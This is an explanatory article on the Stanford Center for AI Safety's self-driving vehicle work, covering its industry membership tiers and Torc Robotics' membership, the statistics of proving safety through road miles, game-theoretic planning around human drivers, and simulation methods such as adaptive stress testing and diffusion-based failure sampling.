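# Self-driving car safety and human-robot interaction research at the Stanford Center for AI Safety

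## What is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and how does it work on self-driving vehicles?

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a research center in Stanford University's School of Engineering. Its faculty develop methods for checking whether systems that use machine learning behave safely. Self-driving vehicles are one of the main applications, alongside aircraft, robots and, more recently, large language models. Companies can join the center for an annual fee, and Torc Robotics, which is developing self-driving trucks, has joined.

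The Stanford Center for AI Safety is separate from the similarly named Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022 and that is best known for a 2023 public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Stanford's center is older, but its exact starting date is unclear. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, reports that no launch announcement could be found; the oldest archived copy of the center's website dates from October 25, 2018. The center was operating by March 2019, when Stanford opened its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) with a "Center for AI Safety" among the partners, according to *Stanford University Unveils Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Pulse 2.0, 2019).

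### From four research groups to a larger center

An early, undated brochure from the Stanford Center for AI Safety lists four professors and their research groups as the whole team. Clark Barrett and David Dill worked on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. Mykel Kochenderfer, of the aeronautics department, worked on decision-making under uncertainty. Dorsa Sadigh designed algorithms for autonomous systems that must interact safely with people. The four were probably the center's founders, though the brochure doesn't call them that.

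The center then had three topics: formal techniques, learning and control, and transparency. Several subtopics, such as safe planning and automatic test case generation, apply directly to self-driving cars, which were not a separate topic.

By the time Duncan Eddy was executive director, the Stanford Center for AI Safety listed fifteen professors, including a legal scholar and an epidemiologist, under the same three topics. Two of the newcomers, Marco Pavone and Mac Schwager, work on autonomous vehicles among other things.

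The current structure appears in the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a membership document from February of that year. Barrett, Kochenderfer and Grace Gao, who works on navigation, are co-directors, and Kiana Jafari is executive director. Below them come sixteen faculty affiliates, and both Dill and Sadigh are now in that group. The center also counts eight postdoctoral and visiting scholars and more than thirty graduate students. It divides its research into five areas:

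- autonomous and safety-critical systems, with self-driving cars as the first example
- verification, validation and assurance, which covers proof, testing and certification (a recognized body's formal acceptance, on stated evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use)
- the safety of foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots
- collaboration between humans and AI, and human oversight
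- trustworthy AI, governance and policy

These labels are fairly loose. In September 2026 the Stanford Center for AI Safety's website listed a different set of five, roughly the three original topics plus governance and human-AI interaction. Vehicle research fits under several headings in either version, and readers can learn little from the divisions about who works with whom.

### What members pay for

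The center runs an industrial affiliates program, Stanford's standard arrangement for companies that want to support a group of researchers and follow their work closely. The program has three tiers in 2026.

| Tier | Fee per year | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | Invitations to the annual summit and speaker events, logo display, discounts on some executive courses |
| Associate | $150,000 | Supporter benefits, access to students for recruiting, a yearly meeting with faculty, involvement in one research theme |
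| Strategic | $300,000 | Associate benefits, a second research theme, twice-yearly faculty meetings, contact with several research groups, support for named research or a named scholar |

Associate and Strategic members can also send a visiting scholar to Stanford for another $75,000, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Affiliates Program* page. The older brochures listed only two membership levels, Associate at $100,000 and Core at $300,000, and Core members took part in a board of advisors. The 2026 benefits don't include a board seat, but the center still advertises "direct influence on research direction" to companies that join.

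A member company can ask for additional money to go to a particular research area or to a named professor's work, and the program director then decides the allocation. The center must share the results of member-funded research with all members and the public, and it releases its software as open source. This requirement covers only the center's own research. For example, the program doesn't require a truck maker that uses a published testing method on its own vehicles to publish its findings.

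The February 2026 document lists two vehicle companies, Torc as a "Core" member and Ford as an additional sponsor. The center gives no amount, date or project for Ford, so the listing shows little more than that Ford has supported the center at some point.

Torc's arrangement is better documented. The company announced its membership on June 17, 2025. Its announcement, *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025), describes the terms in general language. Torc may sponsor, collaborate on and coauthor research at the center, and it gets access to the findings "as they happen". Eddy said the joint work would include efforts to make autonomous driving systems safer and more reliable. The announcement gives no budget or list of projects. It also does not commit Stanford to testing or approving Torc's trucks, so the membership should not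 be read as a safety endorsement.

A week later, in FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025), Jerry Lopez, Torc's senior director of safety assurance, singled out two techniques the company wanted: adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely conditions under which a system fails, and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, such as road images unlike anything in the training data.

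As of December 2026, Torc is still in business and preparing to launch. Daimler Truck disclosed a 91.05% stake in Torc for 2025, according to BTW Media's *The empty seat has a control plane*. In February 2026, Torc extended its public-road testing from Texas and Virginia to the area around Ann Arbor, Michigan (Torc, 2026). In August, it joined Auto-ISAC, the car industry's group for sharing information on cybersecurity threats, according to Guthrie's *Torc Robotics joins Auto-ISAC to strengthen cybersecurity in connected CMVs* (2026). Torc plans to haul freight with no driver aboard in 2027, starting on Interstate 35 between Dallas–Fort Worth and Laredo, according to Autonomy Global's *Torc Robotics*.

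Torc's membership tier and current status are unclear. "Core" is not one of the 2026 tiers. It was the old name for the $300,000 level, which suggests that Torc joined at the top tier, but FleetOwner called the company a "supporting member" and Torc's announcement gave no tier. Memberships come up for renewal every year, and the February 2026 listing falls within Torc's first year, so it doesn't show that Torc is still a member.

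### Whose research is it?

A company that joins the center gains contact with professors who have, or have had, many other employers, sponsors and collaborators. Before joining the Stanford faculty in 2013, Kochenderfer worked on aircraft collision avoidance at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, according to the speaker biography in Stanford HAI's *HAI Monthly Community Building Reception*. Kochenderfer also directs the SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research, a different Stanford center whose purposes, according to the Stanford AI Lab, include making human-driven vehicles safer and enabling self-driving cars. Pavone holds a research post at the chip company NVIDIA. The Center for AI Safety's contribution to a paper on self-driving cars by either professor could therefore range from large to none.

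It helps to sort the research by how closely the center is connected to it:

- Center-funded work is research that the center's members or sponsors paid for through the center.
- Affiliated work is research that the center's faculty did at Stanford with other money.
- Pre-Stanford work is research that those faculty did before they arrived.

Sadigh's best-known research on planning around human drivers began at the University of California, Berkeley, before she joined Stanford. Where research was done and who funded it affect what the center can take credit for and what a company's membership fee can plausibly have produced. When a paper's acknowledgments don't mention funding from the center, it is safer to call the work "affiliated."

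### How a self-driving vehicle works, and how to test one

A self-driving vehicle's driving stack is all the software that drives it, from reading the sensors to steering and braking. The two parts most relevant here are the perception system and the planner. The perception system uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to estimate what is around the vehicle, such as a car 40 meters ahead that is moving at 25 meters per second and drifting left. The planner uses that estimate to choose the vehicle's path and speed. Other software turns the choice into steering, throttle and braking commands. This cycle repeats many times a second.

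Perception relies heavily on machine learning, and its output is an estimate that fog, dust, rain or a dirty lens makes less accurate. Lopez told FleetOwner that a planner with noisy information is "prone to make mistakes about the true world-state". The planner may work as designed and still steer into a car that the perception system has put in the wrong lane. Small delays also matter. At 65 miles per hour a truck covers about 29 meters every second, so detecting a stopped car half a second late uses up nearly 15 meters of braking distance.

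Engineers look for such problems in simulation by running scenarios, which are defined traffic situations such as a car cutting in ahead of a truck. The simulator tracks where everything is. At each step it sends the stack a description of the scene, receives the stack's driving decision, moves all the vehicles forward by a fraction of a second, and repeats. Engineers can vary the gap, the speeds or the weather and rerun the cut-in thousands of times without endangering anyone.

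A simulator can feed the stack at different points. It can generate artificial camera and lidar data, which exercises the perception system but takes a lot of computing and depends on how realistic the images are. Or it can skip perception and give the planner a list of nearby objects with errors mixed in. Lopez described this second approach, which takes less computing, when speaking of disturbances "added to the scene model". It shows how the planner handles bad information, but the engineer needs other data to determine whether the real perception system would ever make those errors.

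Much of this is black-box testing, in which the tester controls the inputs and watches the outputs without using the system's internal workings. This suits a collaboration between a university and a company because the company can keep its code private. It also suits neural networks, whose internal calculations are hard to interpret even with full access. However, a black-box test gives direct evidence only about the inputs tested. Formal verification can cover a whole range of inputs, but it needs a mathematical description of the system's internal workings.

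### Why test driving alone proves little

Serious failures are rare, so a clean record in road testing is only weak evidence that a self-driving vehicle will avoid them.

A simple piece of statistics known as the rule of three shows how weak. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

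(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 trials without a failure, then, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

BTW Media describes a Torc test in which a truck drove for more than five hours with no driver aboard, on a closed multi-lane course, at speeds up to 65 miles per hour. Five hours at a steady 65 would be 325 miles. If each mile counts as a trial, and assuming nothing went wrong, the rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/325, or about one failure every 108 miles. The drive alone can't rule out a rate that high, though nobody thinks the truck is that bad and Torc has plenty of other evidence.

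The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, put the 2023 rate at 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, its operator would need 3/*n* to be no more than that rate, which requires about 238 million miles without a death. One truck driving nonstop at 65 miles per hour would take more than 400 years to cover that distance, and a hundred trucks would take a little over four. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 376 million miles, even if the fleet were as safe as human drivers. Showing that the fleet is at least twice as safe as human drivers would take about 476 million miles with no deaths.

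Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this case in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They used an older rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. Driving that far would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, running nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour.

Demonstrating safety through test driving is harder than the arithmetic implies, partly because test miles aren't independent trials. A thousand dry, sunny miles on the same Texas interstate are much alike and reveal little about driving in snow, which is part of the reason for testing in Michigan. Torc is also using its Michigan trucks to develop its next generation of software, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero with each new version, because an update that fixes one fault can introduce another. The national death rate includes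 city streets, country roads, motorcycles and drunk drivers, whereas interstates have fewer deaths per mile than the average road. A truck that stays on Interstate 35 ought to meet a stricter standard, which takes more miles to demonstrate.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure. US drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so about 1.5 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a self-driving vehicle matches them on this measure. Road testing also reveals near misses and unusual situations that engineers didn't think to simulate. But it is difficult to infer the death rate from these results, because a vehicle could have fewer minor collisions than a human driver and still, very rarely, fail to see a stopped fire engine while driving at full speed.

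Simulation makes it easier to test many miles, but the rule of three still applies. Monte Carlo testing runs many simulations with randomly drawn conditions and counts the failures. It needs about 30 million runs without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 10 million runs. The runs are also only as informative as the simulator is realistic. If the simulated drivers never brake without warning, 30 million runs will contain no crashes caused by sudden braking.

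## How can a self-driving car plan around drivers who react to it?

A self-driving car can plan around human drivers by predicting how they will respond to each move it could make, then choosing the move with the best predicted outcome. Researchers call this interaction-aware planning. Dorsa Sadigh developed a well-known version as a doctoral student, working with Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia.

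Earlier planners mostly treated other cars as moving obstacles. They predicted each car's path as if its driver would not react to other cars, often by assuming it would hold its speed, and then kept out of its way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that this makes self-driving cars "defensive and opaque". In dense traffic, a car that waits for a gap before changing lanes may wait a long time, because drivers often make room only after they see a car begin to move over. The waiting car also gives the people around it few clues about what it plans to do.

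*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) is the fullest account of this pre-Stanford work. It was published after Sadigh had moved to Stanford, but it lists Berkeley DeepDrive, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research as funders.

### The method, step by step

The planner starts with an equation for how the traffic situation changes from one moment to the next:

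x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t))

Here x is the state of the road, including the position, heading and speed of both cars. The self-driving car's steering and acceleration are u_R (R for robot), and the human driver's are u_H. The function f describes how the cars move. The planner controls only u_R, so it needs a prediction of u_H.

That prediction comes from a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the doctoral dissertation, models a driver as someone who roughly maximizes

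r_H = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₅φ₅

The five features φ describe the car's distance from the road's edge, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and distance from the other car. The weights w set how much each feature matters. A driver with a large weight on speed and a small one on keeping clear of other cars will tend to tailgate.

Drivers can't state their weights, so Sadigh estimated them by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from examples of how that person acts. The examples came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The method assumes that the probability of a maneuver is proportional to exp(R_H), where R_H is the driver's total reward over the next few moments. If one maneuver scores 2 points more than another, it is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely. A computer then searches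 for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

The next difficulty is that each driver's best move depends on the other's. Game theory usually looks for an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side could improve by changing its own plan alone. Finding one takes too much computing for a moving car, and people don't work out equilibria at the wheel. Sadigh instead approximated the encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower chooses the best reply. The self-driving car leads. For any plan u_R, the human's predicted reply is

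B(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

and the planner picks the u_R that maximizes the car's own reward, R_R(x, u_R, B(u_R)).

This puts one optimization problem inside another, a computing burden that *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, still counts as a drawback of the approach. Sadigh's planner improves its plan through small adjustments, so it must know how the driver's reply shifts when the plan shifts. At the best reply, a tiny change in u_H no longer raises R_H, so the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

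dB/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

The planner can calculate the right-hand side directly, which brings planning close to real time.

The car carries out only the first step of its plan, then observes what the other driver did and plans again. If the driver speeds up instead of braking, the new plan takes that into account, and the car can drop back if there is still room.

### How accurate does the driver model have to be?

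An invented example shows how much can depend on the prediction. Suppose merging earns the car 5 points if the driver behind brakes and −100 if not, while waiting earns 0. If the driver brakes with probability *p*, merging is worth on average

5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 105*p* − 100

This is positive only if *p* is above 100/105, or about 95%. With an estimate of 97%, merging looks worth 1.85 points. If the true figure is four percentage points lower, at 93%, merging is worth −2.35 points and the car should wait.

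Sadigh's original planner considered only the driver's most likely response, so it treated a driver who would probably brake as one who certainly would. In the example, it would merge even at *p* = 60% and lose 37 points on average. Replanning reduces the danger, but only while the car can still back out. Sadigh named probabilistic prediction as an important next step.

The dissertation also tests how large an error in the driver model the planner can tolerate. Suppose the learned reward for any maneuver is within δ of the driver's true reward. The model could underrate one maneuver and overrate another, each by nearly δ, so the driver might really prefer any maneuver whose learned reward is within 2δ of the best. Sadigh had a computer search those maneuvers for the human actions that would be worst for the car.

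The car was no longer guaranteed to avoid a collision once δ reached 0.11 in a lane change or 0.025 at an intersection. Sadigh then estimated the actual error by asking for 100 choices between pairs of trajectories, and arrived at δ = 0.1 with a stated confidence level of 0.74. The lane change therefore passed by only 0.01, and the intersection failed. A higher confidence level would require a larger δ, which could make the lane change fail too. The test varied only the human's driving, so it leaves out sensor errors and other ways for a planner to fail.

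### Tests with people in a driving simulator

For the first user study, Sadigh recruited ten licensed drivers with at least two years' experience. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the self-driving car's reward function covered ordinary goals such as avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. In the experimental condition, it also rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the human driver.

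| Situation | Effect rewarded | What the car did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, adjacent lanes | Human slows down | Merged in front of the human | People drove slower (p < 0.0001) |
| Highway, car ahead in the same lane | Human moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | People moved further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001) |
| Intersection | Human crosses first | Backed up slightly | More people crossed first (p < 0.0001) |

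The planner chose to back the car up because it predicted that the human would respond by going. Nobody had programmed that move as a signal. Real drivers moved in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

The study shows that the planner could influence people in a simple simulator. It doesn't show that interaction-aware planning is safer than defensive planning, because the car's objective differed between the two conditions. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* provides more direct evidence on efficiency, reporting that the planner was more efficient than one that treated the human as a moving obstacle.

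### Finding out what kind of driver is in the next lane

A model learned from one person will be wrong about many others. Some drivers gladly make room, some never do, and some are looking at their phones. Sadigh's second planner therefore considers several driver types θ, each with its own reward function, and assigns each type a probability b(θ). After every human action it updates those probabilities:

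new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

The planner raises the probability of a driver type, such as attentive or distracted, if a driver of that type would have been likely to take the observed action. It also gets a bonus for actions that are expected to reduce its uncertainty about the type. The car therefore probes, for instance by nudging toward the next lane, because an attentive driver will react and a distracted one may not.

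Eight people aged 21 to 26 tested this in the same simulator. Each drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a mobile phone in others. The car either probed or only watched. Probing identified the driver's state more accurately for both attentive and distracted drivers. Across all runs, with and without probing, the planner gave an average probability of 66% to "attentive" when people were paying attention and 34% when they weren't. That is modest certainty for a decision like the merge above, where the car should go only if it is 95% sure how the other driver will respond.

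Probing is also riskiest with the drivers it is meant to detect, since a distracted person may not react in time. The car usually retreated when a driver seemed distracted, but Sadigh reported that it sometimes came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or collided with it. She attributed this to the car's basic reward function, which didn't balance safety against progress well enough.

Sadigh also worked on learning reward functions without recorded driving. People can show a car how they drive, but they may want it to drive differently. In preference-based learning, a person sees two trajectories, A and B, and picks the better one. The model gives the probability of choosing A as

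1 / (1 + exp(R_H(B) − R_H(A)))

Each answer makes some sets of weights more plausible and others less so. The algorithm designs the next pair so that the two possible answers are as close to equally likely as possible, because a predictable answer would provide little information. In simulation, this method recovered a known reward function faster than less targeted questions or questions chosen from a fixed set.

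In a small study with real users, each person answered ten questions. They tended to prefer driving based on the learned weights to driving based on altered ones. Most ended up with very similar weights, though, so the study didn't show that the method can tailor a car to its owner. Sadigh blamed the similarity on the limited features and the simple simulator.

### Drivers who misjudge risk

These driver models allow for random mistakes, but they always treat the higher-scoring action as more likely. If most people prefer the lower-scoring of two options, the closest prediction such a model can make is 50–50.

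Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, a Stanford study with Sadigh among the authors, replaced this model with one from behavioral economics called cumulative prospect theory. It changes how rewards and probabilities count in a decision. Losses can weigh more than equal gains, and small probabilities can weigh more than they should. For a loss with probability *p*, the adjusted weight is

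w(*p*) = *p*^δ / (*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ)^(1/δ)

where δ is now a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers fit to people's choices. With δ = 0.7, a 5% chance of a fine gets a weight of about 11%.

Thirty people answered online questions about driving a rental car toward a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, most people chose to stop, which was the better choice. When the chance was 5%, most still chose to stop, although accelerating had the better expected outcome. The two models matched people's choices about equally well when the chance was 95%, but the risk-aware model did much better when it was 5%.

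This is good evidence against the older model, but weaker evidence that the new one would predict real traffic. The researchers fitted both models to the choices they were trying to explain, and the risk-aware model has more adjustable parameters. Using it also requires knowing the stakes and probabilities that a driver faces. And participants answered a survey about a single decision rather than actually driving.

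The mistakes in the survey were cautious. A self-driving car waiting to turn left would lose some time if it wrongly expected an oncoming driver to speed through, but the opposite mistake could cause a crash. Kwon and colleagues tested aggressive drivers only in simulation, where the risk-aware model again fit better. The Toyota Research Institute funded the study, which makes it affiliated work.

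### Who goes first?

The Stackelberg approximation assumes that the human knows the car's plan for the next few moments and treats it as settled. Sadigh defended this assumption for short periods, when people can often guess what a car is about to do, but conceded that it would fail with an adversarial driver. It can also fail when two ordinary drivers reach a merge together and each expects the other to yield, because neither treats the other's plan as settled.

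Later planners differ in how they set the leader and follower roles. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), the roles are adaptive, with leading representing an intention to go ahead and following an intention to yield. At a simulated intersection, the planner influenced the human driver's intention without compromising safety. The Stackelberg controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes the role as a yes-or-no input, so something outside the controller must decide who leads.

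Even with a perfect model of the other driver, a self-driving car may not find the best plan. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) mathematically analyzed leaders that learn about a follower while planning, and found that a correct model of the follower's responses doesn't always produce the leader's best strategy. One reason is that the plan that is best at the start may stop being the best partway through, which matters for a car that replans at every step.

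### When influence becomes coercion

In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh presents influence as a benefit and describes the resulting maneuvers as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. But these maneuvers often work because the other driver wants to avoid a crash. The same calculation can produce a normal merge or a car that forces its way through traffic, depending largely on whether the car's reward function gives any weight to the other person's goals.

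Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested what happens when it does. The researchers, from Georgia Tech, Monash University and the Honda Research Institute, had their planner maximize a shared reward:

R_J = αR_R + (1 − α)R_H

The selfishness factor α is 1 if only the car's goal counts and 0 if only the human's does. Twenty-one people drove in a simulator using a keyboard. The human and the automated car started side by side, and each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended.

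| Selfishness factor α | Human failed to change lanes | Automated car failed to change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

People and the car both did best at a setting of 0.6. At that setting, people merged significantly faster than with a fully selfish car, and the car did at least as well. A completely selfless car did badly because nothing made it favor its own target lane, so it wandered between the two lanes, which probably confused people.

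The percentages make the gap between 0.6 and 1 look more certain than it is. The study recorded 325 trials, or roughly 54 per setting, so a 2.1% failure rate is about one failure. The fully selfish setting was also a stand-in for Sadigh's planner. It assumed that the human would help the car reach its goal, whereas Sadigh's planner assumes that humans pursue their own goals. Bansal and colleagues argued that the two assumptions lead to the same plans in this task. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a car can be considerate without doing worse itself, at least when the car and the human driver each need something from the other.

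### From two cars to a road network

Routing a whole fleet involves a similar trade-off between its users' goals and other people's. If every driver takes the quickest road, it fills up and everyone on it slows down. In *Altruistic Autonomy*, Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018) studied parallel roads that human drivers share with automated vehicles, some of whose users will accept a longer trip. In traffic simulations, the best outcome with altruistic routing had a quarter of the average delay of the worst outcome with selfish routing.

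Altruism isn't the only reason for that improvement. Selfish drivers can settle into different traffic patterns, and Sadigh's overview notes that the best of these can be far better than the worst. Parallel roads are also a favorable case. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) proves that adding altruistic drivers reduces total delay on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, if some further conditions hold. City streets often don't have that structure because they have many cross-connections.

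Sadigh's lab, ILIAD, has since largely moved on from driving. As of July 2026, the lab's *Publications* page listed 30 papers dated 2025 or 2026, most of them about robots that handle objects or general methods for training robots. Only one clearly concerns driving. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) used a simulated racetrack to coach people in high-performance driving. The paper doesn't address how a self-driving car should behave around other drivers.

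## How do the researchers find rare failures in simulation?

Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford looks for rare failures by having an algorithm start from a fixed scenario and search for disturbances that lead to a crash. Some studies disturb what the vehicle perceives, for example by shifting the apparent position of a nearby car. Others disturb what people do, so that a driver brakes or speeds up when the planner hasn't predicted it. The search can find a rare failure in far fewer runs than Monte Carlo testing because it uses near misses to guide it.

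Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide this kind of testing into three tasks:

- falsification, which means finding any disturbance that makes the system fail
- most-likely failure analysis, which means finding the most probable of those disturbances
- failure probability estimation, which means working out how often the system fails overall

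The vehicle studies are mostly about finding failures rather than estimating how often they happen. As with other black-box tests, a search that finds no failures doesn't prove the system is safe.

### Which failures are worth finding?

A tester can cause almost any simulated car to crash by having another driver swerve into it head-on at the last moment, but engineers learn little from that. They want to find the failures that are likely to happen, so the search needs a model of how likely each disturbance is.

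For perception errors, a noise trajectory x = (a₁, …, a_T) lists the error added at each of T time steps, and p(x) describes how likely that sequence is. The researchers want to draw samples from

p(x | fail) ∝ 1[collision] · p(x)

The term 1[collision] equals 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't, and ∝ means "proportional to". Harmless noise trajectories therefore get zero probability, while harmful ones keep their original proportions. Suppose only three noise trajectories cause a crash, with probabilities of six, three and one in a million. A perfect sampler would return them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Monte Carlo testing would produce one of the three about once in 100,000 runs.

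Researchers often have to assume p(x). In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) disturbed other drivers while a simulated self-driving car turned left onto a busy road. At every time step, each of these drivers had a 97.6% chance of driving normally, a 1% chance of slowing down moderately and a 1% chance of speeding up moderately. Harsher slowdowns, harsher speedups, switching the turn signal and changing the plan to turn each had a 0.1% chance. The researchers chose these figures themselves because they had no road data.

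The researchers' algorithm worked backward from collisions to calculate the chance of a crash from each traffic state, then favored disturbances that led to dangerous states. This was impractical with five vehicles because there were too many possible states, so the researchers paired the self-driving car with one other vehicle at a time and trained a neural network to combine the results. In one crash, a driver signaled a turn but went straight, and the self-driving car pulled out too early. Real drivers do this too, but the failure's estimated likelihood depends on the assumed 0.1%. The paper's acknowledgments list financial support from the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

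### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The program chooses a disturbance at each time step and earns the highest reward when it causes a crash with likely disturbances.

The method comes from aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the Federal Aviation Administration was developing. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near midair collisions and reported the results to the system's developers. They also built a version that searches for cases where one system fails and another doesn't. Engineers can use it to check whether a software update has introduced new faults.

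*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2018) applied AST to cars. A simulated car approached a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while the program controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's measurements of them. The program found collisions in all three versions of the scenario. The pedestrian was to blame in two of them, so those collisions gave engineers nothing to fix. In the third, the car ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road, and the researchers suggested having it look beyond the curb.

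The reward has changed a little since then. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, who tested Torc's truck planner, gave the program:

- 0 if the run ended in a collision
- −α − c·d_min if it ended without one, where d_min is the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run
- log p(a) at every other time step, where a is the error added at that step

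The researchers set α to 5,000 and c to 1,000. A run in which the truck misses the other car by 2 meters loses 7,000 points, and a run with a 1-meter miss loses 6,000, so the penalty shrinks as the program gets closer to causing a collision. The last term penalizes unlikely errors. The probability of a whole noise trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Adding up log p(a) over a run therefore gives log p(x), and the collision with the highest reward is the most likely one.

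The penalties give causing a crash priority over likelihood. For example, a run that causes a crash with errors whose log-probabilities add up to −3,000 scores −3,000. A run with more ordinary errors, totaling −1,500, scores −8,500 if the truck misses by 2 meters.

AST often finds collisions that the car couldn't have avoided, and it tends to find similar ones repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changes the reward to address both problems. It counts a collision only if the car behaved improperly for more than a set share of the run, as judged by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules on safe distances and proper responses. The car was usually not at fault in collisions found with the old reward, but in most of those found with the new one, it had behaved improperly for more than a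 quarter of the run. To reduce repetition, the new reward also includes a bonus for crashes in which the vehicles and pedestrians took different paths from those in earlier crashes.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

AST is built to find one most likely failure, but engineers usually want to see the whole range. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) for this purpose. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind many image generators, which starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a realistic sample. In DiFS the finished sample is a noise trajectory rather than a picture. Training works as follows:

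1. Draw noise trajectories from p(x), simulate each one and record how close the vehicles came to each other.
2. Keep the least safe share, such as the closest 30%.
3. Train the diffusion model on those noise trajectories, each labeled with its closest distance.
4. Have the model generate new noise trajectories for smaller distances, simulate them, and return to step 2.

Suppose the closest 150 of the first 500 runs bring the vehicles within 6 meters of each other. The model trains on those 150 and generates 500 more, and the closest 150 of these might all be within 3 meters. The cutoff distance keeps shrinking until it reaches a collision. The model doesn't need any crashes to start with because it can learn from runs that were just closer than usual.

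Delecki and colleagues compared the two methods on several simulated systems. On a lunar lander, AST caused a failure in 91% of its runs and DiFS in 67%. But AST generated at least one similar failure for only 3% of the known failures, compared with 88% for DiFS. The researchers needed 2 billion Monte Carlo runs, equivalent to 520 days on a single processor core, to get a reference set of 1,000 failures. The study is affiliated work, and Nissan helped to fund it.

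*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to a four-way intersection. DiFS started every run from the same situation, but the new model took the vehicles' starting positions and speeds as input and could generate failures for any of them. The self-driving car entered from the south and the other car from one of four directions. The researchers trained a separate model for each direction, keeping the least safe 10% of runs each time.

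| Other car enters from | Monte Carlo failure rate | Diffusion model failure rate | Known failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| South (same road) | 1 in 688,000 | 21.3% | 80% |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 43% |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 78% |
| North (oncoming) | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 90% |

The diffusion model produced failures about 150,000 times as often as Monte Carlo testing when the other car came from the south, but only about six times as often when it came from the north. It helped most where failures were rarest. Its coverage of known failures was less consistent, and it missed more than half of them when the other car came from the west.

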